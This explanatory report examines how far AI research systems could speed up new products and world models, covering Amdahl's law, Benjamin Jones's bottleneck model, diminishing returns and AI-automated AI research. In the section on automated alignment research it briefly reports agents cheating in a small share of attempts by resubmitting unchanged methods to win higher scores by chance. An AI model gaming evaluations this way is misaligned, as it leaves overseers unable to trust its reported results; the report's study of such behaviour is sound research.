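# How far AI systems doing research could speed up new products and models of the world

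## What is being sped up, and how speed is measured

Research is organised work to discover something that nobody yet knows, or to make something that nobody can yet make. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now do parts of this work that only people used to do: they search the literature, propose hypotheses, plan experiments, write code and interpret data. Estimates of how much sooner results will arrive differ enormously. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), in *AI in Science*, quote both ends of the range. The economist Daron Acemoglu thinks large changes to the process of science are unlikely within ten years. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, expects biology to make fifty to a hundred years of progress in five to ten years. The estimates differ partly because people disagree about the technology, and partly because they use the word "faster" for different quantities.

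This report considers products and world models as the two outputs of research. A product is something people can use, such as an app, a drug, an alloy or a new AI system. For example, a gardener who grows the same tomato in three soils and weighs the crop is doing research, and a potting mix that a company sells based on the result is a product. A world model is any model, written by hand or learned from data, that predicts how a physical or social system will behave, such as the model behind the forecast in a phone's weather app. Computer scientists often use the term only for neural networks that predict what a robot or a game character will encounter next, but here it also includes models such as a set of equations for the spread of influenza.

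### Where the question came from

The statistician I. J. Good raised the question in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), where he imagined a machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design a better one, which could then do the same. Good called the outcome an "intelligence explosion" and the first such machine the last invention that people need ever make. His argument concerns design, but someone or something must still build the better machine and test whether it works, and much of the later disagreement is about how long that takes.

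Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined "transformative AI" as AI that brings on a transition at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Under a more detailed version of the definition, AI would qualify if it could do everything that human scientists do, without human help, in developing a technology that drives such a transition. In a later essay, *Forecasting Transformative AI, Part 1*, Karnofsky argued that the scarcity of human minds holds back innovation, and that AI systems that can do a scientist's whole job and copy themselves would end that scarcity.

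Eric Drexler's report *Reframing superintelligence* (2019) takes an engineering approach, treating AI systems as products of research and development that perform tasks, not as minds with aims of their own. Drexler's essay *The Platform*, in AI Prospects, describes advancing AI as a growing capacity to design, develop, produce, deploy and adapt complex systems. This list is the more helpful guide to what a speed-up has to cover because it continues past invention to the point where people use the result.

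### Prediction tools and AI research systems

A prediction tool does one scientific task. AlphaFold, for example, predicts a protein's folded shape from its amino acid sequence, and people decide which proteins to look at and what to do with the shapes. An AI research system carries out several steps of the research itself. *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, by Blekhman, discusses two that appeared in *Nature* in 2026: Co-Scientist, from Google DeepMind, and Robin, from the nonprofit laboratory FutureHouse. Both generate hypotheses and analyse data, and both did in hours the reading and interpretation that usually take a team weeks or months. Robin found a possible drug for the dry form of macular degeneration, an eye disease that is among the main reasons people go blind.

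The difference matters when assigning credit for a speed-up, because an AI research system may itself use prediction tools. Suppose a team needs twelve months to find a promising molecule by hand, four months with a prediction tool, and two months when an AI research system runs the same tool. A fair comparison changes one thing at a time, so the baseline for the system is four months, and it has made the work twice as fast. Comparing two months with twelve would credit the system with a factor of six, most of which comes from the tool and the decades of data collection behind it. The opposite mistake is to credit a prediction tool with a whole drug when it shortened only one step of the drug's development.

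### From question to use

Agrawal and colleagues divide science into four stages: finding a question, finding an idea that might answer it, designing something specific to try, and testing it. Drexler's account continues through production and deployment. Combining the two accounts and adding the checks and permissions that most products need gives a path of eight steps.

A new drug goes through all of these steps. The idea might be that blocking a certain malfunctioning protein would treat a disease. Design produces particular molecules that might bind to the protein. In the experiment, a laboratory makes the molecules and tests them on proteins, cells and animals, and analysis turns the measurements into a finding. Verification establishes whether the finding holds up, for instance by repeating the experiment or comparing a prediction with new data. Production makes the drug in quantity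 at an affordable price. Approval is the decision by a regulator or an ethics board that people may take it, and often depends on long trials. Adoption comes last, when doctors change what they prescribe. Few projects go through these steps in order, because a failed test often sends the team back to the design or the question. Some products skip steps. For example, an app needs no factory, and forecasters can check a new weather model against last year's weather.

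Different things slow the different steps:

- Data: a learned model needs examples, and in many fields nobody has yet made the measurements.
- Compute: trial runs and training take computing power, which costs money and exists in limited supply.
- Experiment time: cells grow and mice age at their own pace, and some disease models give no first reading until the animals are old.
- Human judgement: somebody must decide which question is worth asking and whether a surprising result is a discovery or a mistake, often with little data to go on.
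- Approval: ethics boards, regulators and data-access committees can each take many months.
- Production: factories, fleets and trained staff take years to build up or replace.

Blekhman's list of delays in biomedicine shows how much of the time research takes is spent outside the laboratory. A grant takes 12 to 18 months from submission to award, if it is awarded at all, and recruiting people for a clinical study takes years. On this account, Karnofsky was wrong to suppose that minds are the scarce input, because a million more artificial scientists would face the same delays. The two positions may apply to different fields, since a mathematician's work is nearly all thought, while a cancer trial is mostly waiting for patients.

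### Four things people call acceleration

A task speed-up is how many times faster one step gets done, and it is the easiest kind of speed-up to claim. Early users of Kosmos, a newer system from FutureHouse, estimated that it does six months of research in a day. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, has described AlphaFold's output as a billion years of doctoral students' time done in one year. His figure counts the time the work would have taken by hand, but nobody would have done most of it by hand, and drug development did not become a billion times faster.

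Even a modest task speed-up is hard to measure well. Between February and June 2025, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, ran a trial that randomly assigned experienced programmers' tasks to be done with or without AI. The tools of that time made the programmers about 20% slower, but they believed they had become about 20% faster. METR began a second trial with newer tools in August 2025, but judged the results unreliable (METR, 2026) because many programmers refused to take part if they might have to work without AI. Their refusal probably made the measured benefit too small.

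Lower cost is a separate gain from speed. A program that takes as long as a technician but costs a hundredth as much does not by itself speed anything up, but it lets the laboratory afford a hundred runs for what one used to cost. *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (Jones, 2025) bases its economic model on cost. In the model, a laboratory gives a task to a machine only when the machine yields more per dollar than a person, and the main outcome is progress per dollar.

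An end-to-end speed-up is how many times sooner the finished product or model arrives, counting every step. Other measures of speed matter little to a patient waiting for a treatment.

A higher rate of progress means that some outcome, such as survival after a heart attack or the accuracy of a five-day forecast, improves by more each year than it used to. This can happen without an end-to-end speed-up. If drug companies run twice as many ten-year projects at once, twice as many drugs arrive each year, but each still takes ten years. An end-to-end speed-up can also happen without a lasting increase in the rate. If each project shrinks from ten years to five but companies start no more projects than before, a burst of drugs arrives early, and then the number per year returns to its old level.

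Agrawal and colleagues calculate scientific productivity by multiplying the productivity of their four stages, so doubling any one stage doubles the total, and the formula sets no limit on how much one tool can add. This makes most sense for gains in quality, such as higher success rates. If one candidate molecule in ten passes a test, a team needs ten tests on average to find a good one. A tool that raises the success rate to one in five halves the number of tests needed, although each test takes just as long. Agrawal and colleagues still expect slow stages such as clinical trials to hold back the total, perhaps for a long time.

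### Elasticity, and one company's figures

Economists measure how strongly an input affects an output by its elasticity, the percentage change in the output when the input rises by one per cent. With an elasticity of 1, both rise by the same percentage. With an elasticity of 0.5, one per cent more input gives half a per cent more output. A constant elasticity acts as an exponent, so if it is 0.5, multiplying the input by eight multiplies the output by 8^0.5, or about 2.8.

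Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that the company's staff were each producing eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024, but warned that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, used the figure to estimate the effect on research as a whole, though not all of Kwa's colleagues accept the analysis. If researchers used to spend half their time on code, and AI helps with nothing else, eight times the code gives 2.8 times the output per researcher. Kwa lowers this to about 2.5 because some of the new code is probably wordier than the old, or barely useful.

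AI research also needs computing power, which faster programming does not increase. Kwa borrows an estimate from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which the pace of progress has an elasticity of 0.55 to researchers' labour and 0.45 to compute. On that estimate, 2.8 times the labour with the same compute gives 1.8 times the progress, and doubling the pace would take about 3.5 times the labour. This agrees with Anthropic's statement in April 2026 that AI was "well short of" doubling its overall pace, though the elasticities are estimates and the agreement does not prove them right. Headlines may report "eight times", "two and a half times" or "less than twice", and all three can be true of the same company in the same months.

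The claim that AI makes staff four times as productive is vague. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* proposes a stricter reading, in which the AI is worth as much to the company as having every technical employee do four hours of work in each hour without it.

### Amdahl's law

In 1967 the computer engineer Gene Amdahl set out a limit on what a computer gains from extra processors. The same arithmetic applies to any project whose steps follow one another. Let p be the share of the total time that the improvement touches, and s the number of times faster that share becomes. The whole then speeds up by

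S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s).

If AI makes half of a ten-year project instantaneous, the project still takes five years, so S is 2. A better AI can raise S only by speeding up the remaining half.

| Share of a ten-year project that AI speeds up | Speed-up of that share | New length | End-to-end speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 100 times | 9.5 years | 1.05 times |
| 30% | instantaneous | 7 years | 1.4 times |
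| 50% | 10 times | 5.5 years | 1.8 times |
| 50% | instantaneous | 5 years | 2 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 1.9 years | 5.3 times |
| 90% | instantaneous | 1 year | 10 times |

The overall speedup depends more on how much of the work AI accelerates than on how much faster it makes each part. A tenfold gain across nine-tenths of the work beats an infinite gain across half of it. The 5% row is Blekhman's example of a project in which reading and forming hypotheses take that share of the time. The 30% row comes from Duraisamy (2025), who guesses in *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality* that AI could address perhaps 30% of what holds back aviation, where airlines must also retrain pilots and replace fleets worth hundreds of billions of dollars. Both shares are illustrative, not measured, yet the overall speedup depends almost entirely on them.

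The law also assumes that people keep doing the same work in the same proportions. In 1988 the computer scientist John Gustafson objected that people with faster machines take on bigger problems. Anthropic's figures support this. If coding had been half the job and each piece of research still needed the same amount of code, total code output could at most have doubled, however fast coding became. It rose eightfold, so the researchers must have changed what they do. The value of the extra code is less certain.

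The slow steps can also be made faster. Blekhman describes a start-up called Capable, which announced a laboratory that goes from an AI-designed drug to experimental data in 24 hours. Only one of its six components designs drugs with AI. Much of the time saved came from an in-house animal facility, protocols approved in advance and veterinarians on standby. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World* (AI Prospects), Drexler predicts that organisations will often remove bottlenecks by replacing whole processes, or will go around the institutions that cause them. Capable is an example of this, but its 24 hours end at the first laboratory results. Trials in people come afterwards and take years.

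## How unautomated tasks limit the pace of progress

Amdahl's law treats the length of each step in a project as fixed. But when one step becomes cheap, a real laboratory can spend the savings on the steps that are still slow. Benjamin Jones, an economist at Northwestern University, includes this response in a model of how much faster a field would progress, per dollar of research spending, if AI did more of the work. In his model, the speedup depends on the share of tasks that machines do, how well they do them, and how much the remaining tasks hold back overall progress.

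### The model

Jones starts with an outcome that researchers want to improve, such as survival after a heart attack, and calls its level Z. The speed at which Z improves is given by an "idea production function", a formula that turns research work into progress:

rate of progress = ζ × Z^φ × [average of r(j)^θ over all tasks]^(1/θ)

- r(j) is how much of task j the laboratory completes. A task might be purifying a protein, reading the literature or running a regression.
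- θ (theta) is the complementarity between tasks. It is below zero in this model, and the further below, the stronger the bottleneck.
- φ (phi) is the effect of past progress on further progress. If φ is above zero, each advance makes the next one easier. If it is below zero, each advance makes the next one harder.
- ζ (zeta) is a constant that converts work into units of progress. It cancels out when we compare progress with and without better AI.

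In the model, people can do every task, but machines can do only a fraction γ (gamma), the automation share. Their average productivity at those tasks is M. Machines include microscopes and centrifuges as well as AI. The laboratory picks the cheaper option for each task and divides its budget so that Z rises as fast as possible.

The value of θ determines what kind of average the formula takes. If the laboratory completes 1 unit of one task and 9 units of another, θ = 1 gives the ordinary average, 5, θ = 0 gives the geometric mean, 3, and θ = −1 gives the harmonic mean, 1.8. As θ falls towards minus infinity, the result falls towards the smaller number, 1. If the 9 grows without limit, the ordinary average and the geometric mean do too, but the harmonic mean never exceeds 2. Jones made the same point in a talk, the San Francisco Fed's *AI in Research & Development* (2026), saying that bottlenecks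 prevent infinite results.

### Why infinite ability gives a finite gain

In Jones's main examples, θ is −1. Machines take a third of research spending, because official statistics for the US and other rich countries put labour's share at about two-thirds. How much faster would the field progress if machines became infinitely productive at everything they already do?

With θ = −1, progress is inversely proportional to the average of 1/r(j), so 1/r(j) measures the drag that task j puts on the project. When the laboratory divides its budget optimally, a task's share of the drag equals its share of the spending. Machine tasks take a third of the budget, so they cause a third of the drag. Once they take no effort, two-thirds of the drag remains, which multiplies progress by 3/2. The laboratory can also move the money it spent on machines to the human tasks, which then get 3/2 times as much as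 before, and this multiplies progress by 3/2 again. Together, the two effects multiply progress by 3/2 × 3/2 = 2.25.

In the other cases, we likewise find the share of the original drag that remains and divide 1 by its square.

| What becomes infinitely productive | Share of the drag that remains | Limit on the rate of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Half of present machine tasks | 1 − 1/6 = 5/6 | 1.44 times |
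| All present machine tasks | 2/3 | 2.25 times |
| All of these, plus 25% of human tasks | 2/3 × 0.75 = 1/2 | 4 times |
| All of these, plus 50% of human tasks | 2/3 × 0.5 = 1/3 | 9 times |
| All of these, plus 90% of human tasks | 2/3 × 0.1 = 1/15 | 225 times |

The first row is the most realistic picture of AI that only improves at what machines already do, since much of the non-labour budget pays for buildings, materials and instruments. These costs also matter at the bottom of the table. If AI took over 90% of human tasks but half of current machine spending still went on things AI cannot improve, 1/15 + 1/6 of the drag would remain, and the limit would be about 18 times instead of 225.

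Jones sets the bar for "transformative" AI at a tenfold rise in the rate of progress, because the industrial revolution raised economic growth by roughly ten to twenty times. For a tenfold rise, the remaining share of the drag must fall to 1/√10, or about 0.32. Human tasks start at 0.67 of the drag, so people can keep at most 47% of them, and AI must take over the other 53%. If AI takes over less than that, no amount of intelligence is enough. As AI takes over more than that, it needs less ability to reach the target. If it takes over 60% of human tasks, machines need to become about a hundred times as productive, and at 80% about ten times is enough. This is Jones's answer to Amodei's question about the "marginal returns to intelligence".

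There is also a limit to how much automation alone can speed up progress. Suppose machines do half of all tasks for a third of the spending, which implies they are about four times as cost-effective as people at those tasks. If machines with the same advantage took over the remaining tasks, progress would be 2.25 times as fast. If machines were only slightly cheaper than people, replacing every researcher would barely speed up progress.

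All these figures measure progress per dollar, and the squaring assumes that extra money speeds up the slow tasks. If the money only pays for more projects at once, it doesn't make any of them finish sooner, and each project's end-to-end speed-up follows Amdahl's law alone. In that case, if shares of spending are also shares of time, the 2.25-fold gain falls to 1.5-fold, the 225-fold gain falls to 15-fold, and a tenfold end-to-end speed-up requires AI to automate 85% of human tasks instead of 53%.

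### Estimating θ

The limits in the table depend heavily on the assumption that θ is −1. Jones takes this value from a 2019 study with Mohammad Ahmadpoor, *Decoding team and individual impact in science and invention*, which relates the impact of a team's work to the impact of its individual members. Ahmadpoor and Jones fitted a formula like the one above to each of hundreds of scientific and technological fields. They found θ below zero in every field and close to −1 in the median field, which means that a weak member usually lowers a team's impact by more than a strong member raises it.

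Jones acknowledges that the study compared people rather than machines, but argues that the same principles apply. That is a large extrapolation. Colleagues share tasks, catch each other's mistakes and choose whom to work with, so a weak colleague is not quite the same as a slow task. Researchers also differ from each other much less than a computer differs from a clerk with a pencil, and a curve fitted to small differences may be badly wrong for huge ones. The study is good evidence that θ is below zero for research teams, but much weaker evidence that θ is −1 for a laboratory full of AI systems.

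Jones also offers a rough test that needs no data on teams, which is to ask how much damage one mistake does. If failure at a single task ruins the whole project, θ must be zero or lower. A rocket without an engine does not fly, however good its other parts are. Most AI benchmarks use an ordinary average, which suits an exam, where 98% is an excellent mark, but failure in the other 2% can destroy a rocket. High benchmark scores can therefore greatly overstate how much an AI system would contribute to a project.

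Researchers could get a better estimate by listing a project's tasks, varying how well each one is done, and measuring the effect on the final result. PaperBench, a 2025 benchmark, provides part of the groundwork by splitting the replication of 20 machine-learning papers into 8,316 tasks that can be graded separately. The best AI system in that study completed 21% of them. This is an early and now dated estimate of the automation share for one kind of research, but estimating θ would also require changing the inputs.

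### Computers and telescopes

History also suggests that bottlenecks matter, because an enormous improvement in one important task has not produced a comparable improvement in the whole economy. In the San Francisco Fed talk, Jones pointed out that the number of calculations a dollar buys has grown by a factor of about 10^17 in five decades. Over the same period, total factor productivity, the economy's output for a given amount of labour and capital, roughly tripled.

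Unautomated tasks also seem to limit progress within research. Statistical software can run a regression on a million observations in seconds. By hand, it would take a lifetime and probably contain an error. But economists do not seem to be advancing their understanding of the economy ten times faster than before. Telescopes and microscopes have vastly extended human sight, but researchers still struggle with dark matter and many diseases. Charles Jones, a different economist from Benjamin Jones, gives one reason in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026): computers invert matrices very quickly, but people must still decide which matrix to invert. New tools can also create new work for people. Commenting on Benjamin Jones's paper, the economist Bronwyn Hall noted that computers transformed key tasks in particle physics while people continued to do a large share of the important ones.

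This evidence suggests that the slow tasks matter a great deal, but it compares progress after computers with progress before them, rather than with how fast progress would have been without them. If discoveries were getting harder throughout this period, computers may have prevented a severe slowdown, and a steady pace would hide their contribution.

In *Past Automation and Future A.I*, Charles Jones and Tonetti (2026) model how the US economy would have grown if no more tasks had been automated after 1950, but machines had improved at the already automated tasks as fast as they really did. Without the new automation, 87% of the growth in total factor productivity between 1950 and 2023 disappears. Most of the benefit therefore came from using machines for more tasks rather than from improving them at the old ones, which supports Benjamin Jones's emphasis on the automation share. The 87%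 is a rough figure, because Jones and Tonetti estimated which tasks had been automated, and when, by asking ChatGPT, a measurement they call "heroic".

### Why the first burst may fade

The multiples in Benjamin Jones's model apply at the moment AI improves, while Z is still at its old level. Progress after that depends on φ. If each advance makes the next one harder, progress speeds up at first, then slows as the easier discoveries are used up.

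There is a lot of evidence that sustaining progress takes more and more research. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) compared growth in several areas with the number of researchers working on them. Computer chips have doubled in density about every two years for decades, but keeping up that pace now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. The 2017 working paper of the same title estimated that research effort across the US economy had grown 23-fold since the 1930s, while research productivity (the percentage growth per researcher) had fallen by a factor of 41, halving every 13 years on average. Research on crop yields, cancer treatment and heart disease mostly showed the same pattern.

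How quickly a burst of growth fades depends on β (beta), which Bloom and colleagues calculate by dividing the yearly fall in research productivity by the yearly growth in the outcome. In Jones's notation, β is 1 − φ. For chips, productivity fell by about 7% a year while density grew by 35%, so β is 0.2. For the whole economy, β is about 3.4. If AI made research ten times as productive overnight and nothing else changed afterwards, growth would jump tenfold, then fall to half that rate once the outcome had risen by a factor of 2^(1/β). For the whole economy this factor is only 1.23, so growth that started at ten times the usual 1.5% a year would halve within about two years. For chips the factor is 32, so density would rise much further before its growth halved.

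Chip research therefore had much milder diminishing returns than the economy as a whole, even though its research productivity fell faster. Productivity fell fast because companies kept adding researchers, who used up ideas sooner. AI could sustain a burst of progress in the same way if it kept getting better at research, which is one reason feedback from AI to AI research matters so much.

Some economists doubt that ideas are getting harder to find. In *R&D Capital and the Idea Production Function*, Growiec, McAdam and Mućk (2023) measure ideas by patent applications instead of productivity growth. Applications per researcher in the US rose by about 1% a year between 1968 and 2019. They argue that ideas now need more sophisticated equipment, and that laboratories do not have enough of it. Marginal Revolution's *Growth is getting harder to find, not ideas* (2026) presents a study of patenting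 by US firms over 45 years. That study also found that patents per unit of research input rose, and it found a fairly steady link between growth in a firm's patents and growth in its labour productivity.

Patents are an awkward measure, though, because firms may be patenting a larger share of their inventions, or less valuable ones. Growiec and colleagues accept that this could partly explain the rise in applications. Bloom and colleagues measure what people finally get, such as higher crop yields, which is closer to what matters for new products. The disagreement affects how long a burst of AI-driven progress could last. If the real shortage is of equipment, the burst could last for as long as laboratories can get enough instruments and computers, but more equipment will help less if the easy discoveries are running out.

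### Slow sectors hold back the economy a second time

A tenfold acceleration in one field would not make the economy grow ten times faster. Living standards depend on many goods and services, and Benjamin Jones argues that slow sectors hold back the economy just as slow tasks hold back a field. Jones calls this a "double bottleneck". Similarly, if every cancer were cured, people would still die of heart disease or live with dementia, so a large increase in healthy lifespan requires progress on many diseases at once.

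Economists call the effect of slow sectors Baumol's cost disease. When a good becomes very cheap, people spend a smaller share of their income on it and a larger share on goods that have not become cheaper. A combine harvester can bring in millions of pounds of corn in a day, but a restaurant meal takes about as much work as it did fifty years ago. Americans now spend much more on meals out than on computers. Jones and Tonetti found that the share of US business income paid for computers rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% during the dot-com boom, then fell to 3.0%, even though computers had spread everywhere.

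They also calculate how much total output would rise if some part of the economy became infinitely productive and nothing else changed. The result depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which measures how easily more of one input can make up for less of another. It is related to θ by σ = 1/(1 − θ), so a θ of −1 corresponds to a σ of 0.5. If the improved part makes up a share s of the economy, total output rises by a factor of (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ)).

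Software is about 2% of the US economy, so with σ = 0.5, infinitely productive software would raise total output by only about 2%. If AI did all cognitive work, which Jones and Tonetti put at a third of the economy, output would rise by 50% with σ = 0.5, and by less than 20% with their preferred value of 0.3. With σ = 0.75, it would more than triple. These one-time gains show how little one sector can directly increase the output of the rest. They are a poor guide to what AI could do for research, because they leave out any discoveries that better software or automated cognitive work might lead to.

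Even a modest acceleration would matter a lot if it lasted. At 1.8% a year, productivity grows about fifteenfold in 150 years. If growth were only 1.44 times as fast, as in the first row of the table above, the rate would be 2.6% and productivity would grow about fiftyfold.

### Arguments for weaker bottlenecks

Growiec and colleagues treat research equipment and researchers as two inputs and measure how well one can substitute for the other. Their estimate of σ, 0.7 to 0.8, is much more favourable to AI and corresponds to a θ between −0.4 and −0.25. Their data cover machines, so in that respect they are more relevant here than data on teams. The table below puts different values of σ into Benjamin Jones's formula, again with machines taking a third of research spending.

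| σ | θ | Where the value comes from | Limit if all present machine tasks become infinitely productive | Human tasks that infinitely able AI must take over for a tenfold rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | −2.3 | Jones and Tonetti, for the whole economy | 1.8 times | 70% |
| 0.5 | −1 | Jones, from research teams | 2.25 times | 53% |
| 0.7 | −0.4 | Growiec and colleagues, low end | 3.9 times | 25% |
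| 0.8 | −0.25 | Growiec and colleagues, high end | 7.6 times | 5% |

A seemingly small difference in θ determines whether a tenfold rise requires automating most human tasks or almost none. But the bottom two rows are probably too optimistic. Jones and Tonetti note that when machines become cheaper, firms also use them for more tasks, so equipment seems to replace people more easily than one task can replace another. Estimates based on total equipment and total labour therefore give an upper bound for σ between tasks. The same reasoning suggests that bottlenecks weaken over time, because a laboratory can automate much more over twenty years than in a month, when it has to work with the tasks and machines it already has.

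θ probably also differs between fields. Benjamin Jones expects AI to have its largest effects where the whole job already happens on a computer, as in software and the design of algorithms. In cancer research, somebody still has to pick up a pipette. Within one field, the answer may depend on how we define the product. Predicting a protein's shape is now almost entirely a computing task, while turning that knowledge into a medicine is not.

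Another reply is that the list of tasks can change. Farmers have always tilled the soil, but they have done it by hand, with an ox and plough, and now with a GPS-guided tractor. Jones and Tonetti include such changes in their model as new procedures for an old task. It is harder to answer the objection that they assume new ideas spread across all tasks in a fixed pattern. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) expects people to aim innovation at the bottlenecks, where it is most profitable. Benjamin Jones's model supports this. As machines improve, each further 1% improvement adds less to progress, while the slow tasks take a growing share of the budget, so a company that sped up those tasks could make a lot of money.

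Simulation is one way to automate research tasks that used to need people and equipment. AlphaFold can give researchers a usable protein structure that they would otherwise have had to determine in the laboratory, which raises the automation share in the model. GNoME, a system from Google DeepMind, proposed about ten times as many stable materials as researchers already knew. But the data and theory behind a simulation limit its accuracy, and a company that wants to sell a material must still make and test it. Simulation helps most when it lets researchers skip experiments that would have failed.

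Coey also argues that the parameters in these models may change, since economists estimated them from decades in which AI could do very little research. AI might make it easier to combine old discoveries, which would raise φ and make a burst last longer. It might act as a new kind of worker whose numbers grow with investment instead of with the human population. People and machines might also do a bottleneck task together, so that better machines make the people faster. In Jones and Tonetti's model, by contrast, better computers don't make people more productive at tasks that people do alone.

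Most of these replies are compatible with Benjamin Jones's formula. If they are right, the automation share will rise faster, or θ is closer to zero, than the historical evidence suggests. Nobody has yet measured either number well for research with current AI systems. Coey also admits that suggesting extensions to a growth model is much easier than building them.

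## AI research: AI systems that help build better AI

AI research offers unusually good evidence on the two most important numbers in Benjamin Jones's model, the automation share and the strength of the bottlenecks. It produces new AI models, nearly all of the work happens on computers, and a company can use a better model in its own laboratory almost immediately. Unlike a drug or an alloy, the new model then helps to build its successor.

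A typical project begins with an idea, for instance that a model would learn more if somebody removed the duplicate pages from its training text. A researcher designs an experiment, such as training one small model on the cleaned text and another on the original. Programmers write the code and run it. The researcher then decides whether the difference between the two models is real and whether it would hold in a model thousands of times larger. Once enough changes have passed such tests, the company trains the final model.

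### How much of the work AI does

AI systems now do most of the programming at Anthropic. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI's share of the code approved there rose from a few per cent in January 2025 to more than 80% in May 2026. Between March and August 2026, the share of the company's research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% to 26%. This second figure comes closer than the share of code to measuring how much of the work is automated, but it covers only one company, which measured it itself.

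AI also helps with the steps before and after programming. Google reports using it, to varying degrees, for technical design and for coming up with research ideas. One automated pipeline generated ideas, ran the experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review at a workshop of a leading machine-learning conference. Chan and colleagues point out that workshops can have laxer standards than the main conference.

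### Choosing experiments

Experiments take up scarce chips even when nobody learns from them, so a laboratory gains a lot from choosing experiments well. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested this skill separately from programming. The model under test described experiments in words, and a second AI agent, the same one in every run, wrote and ran the code and reported the results. For comparison, 24 human experts did the same job with the same coding agent.

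The test consists of eight secret tasks. In a similar task, published as an example, participants choose 500 million tokens (fragments of words) of training text from a messy pool of about 5 billion in nine languages. The goal is for a small model trained on this text to predict clean text well in all nine. Each participant could use one Nvidia H100 chip for 40 hours of computing over at most five days.

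Jaffe and Sherburn measured how much computing each participant needed to reach a given score. The best of 20 models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert on each task, meaning it would need about 17 hours of experiments to match a score that took the expert 40. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37, mostly because results differed greatly between tasks. An average run cost $282 with Opus 5.5 and $9,123 with an expert.

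Since December 2025, the efficiency of the leading models, meaning how quickly they reach a good result, has doubled about every three months, compared with every 14 months before that. But the best scores they reach in 40 hours, measured against the experts' scores, have doubled every 14.6 months both before and since then.

None of the 540 model submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn examined for originality contained a component new to the literature. The stronger ones mostly combined published techniques, and the weaker ones mostly tuned a known recipe. The experts invented nothing either. Of their submissions, 72% combined published techniques, 20% tuned a known recipe and 8% modified a technique. Forty hours on one chip may be too little for invention, in which case the test cannot show whether people or models would invent more given more time.

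The experts were better at judging whether a result was real. The strongest ones first measured how much scores varied between identical runs, then ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1, another leading model, rarely repeated an experiment to check whether the result was due to chance.

The tasks were also more clear-cut than most research, because participants could always find out how well they were doing. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring rule on four tasks, the efficiency of two models fell by half or more. Four tasks are too few to be confident about the size of the drop, and the comparison put the models at a disadvantage because the experts they were measured against had known the rule. TasteVal also does not test the choice of which problem to work on.

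### Developing whole methods

Anthropic has also let AI research systems develop and test their own methods. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked them to correct ten kinds of bad behaviour in small language models, including lying under pressure and agreeing with a user's mistaken beliefs. This is alignment research, which tries to make AI systems behave as people intend.

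For each behaviour, four agents first surveyed the literature. Five more, running on Claude Opus 4.8, then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each wrote a short paper proposing a method before seeing any results. After a monitoring program approved the code, the agent trained the small model on one chip for about half an hour and received a score. All five could see and build on one another's results.

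Each method's score was how much of the gap between the untrained model's behaviour and perfect behaviour it closed, averaged over three to five benchmarks. Chen and colleagues report that the best methods closed between 26% of the gap, when the problem was agreeing with mistaken users, and 96%, when it was exploiting loopholes in a stated goal. These methods also improved behaviour on a benchmark the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

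For comparison, 28 human researchers with an average of 2.5 years' experience in AI safety each spent up to eight hours developing ideas for seven of the ten behaviours. The best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven, taking an average of 6.4 hours to overtake it. For deception, Anthropic reports that the AI systems closed 85% of the gap and the human researchers closed 20%.

This comparison strongly favours the AI systems. The researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the AI systems learned from every attempt. The AI score is also the best of roughly 150 noisy ones, so some of its lead is luck. Chen and colleagues therefore do not treat it as a direct contest. A fairer test compared 30 runs that started from a human idea with 30 in which the AI chose its own direction, and the results were similar. For this kind of problem, a good first idea seems to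 matter little when a system can easily test a hundred others.

The methods may also have impaired instruction following. Scores for it fell in all ten cases, and by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. These methods still passed the check for lost ability because it could reliably detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points. The agents cheated in 2.4% of attempts, usually by resubmitting an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance, but none of these attempts became a reported result.

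In a smaller trial, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly stronger model. The model trained on its best dataset scored 65% on an audit of the same ten behaviours, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after full alignment training. That dataset had only about 2,400 examples, but the audit covers a small part of what the full training is meant to achieve.

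In an earlier experiment, nine of Anthropic's agents looked for a way to train a model without correct labels that would work as well as training with them. They closed 97% of the performance gap after 800 hours of combined work, at a cost of about $18,000.

### Judging proposals and finding bugs

In all these experiments, people had already chosen the problem and built a way to score the answer. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether AI can judge which safety research is worth doing. It measures how often AI agrees with experienced researchers about which of two proposals is better, whereas the similarly named TasteVal measures what happens when somebody runs the chosen experiments.

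An AI model wrote the proposals. Researchers scored them, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals for which the researchers were confident and the two scores were at least two points apart on a five-point scale. They estimate that another human researcher would agree with the preferred choice 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time. With so few pairs, that is barely distinguishable from the 50% expected from guessing.

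Baig and colleagues also found that Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the strongest models on general tests of AI agents. A laboratory therefore could not yet use these models in place of its researchers' opinions. The low scores do not prove that the models' judgement is bad, since the researchers could be wrong about which proposals would succeed.

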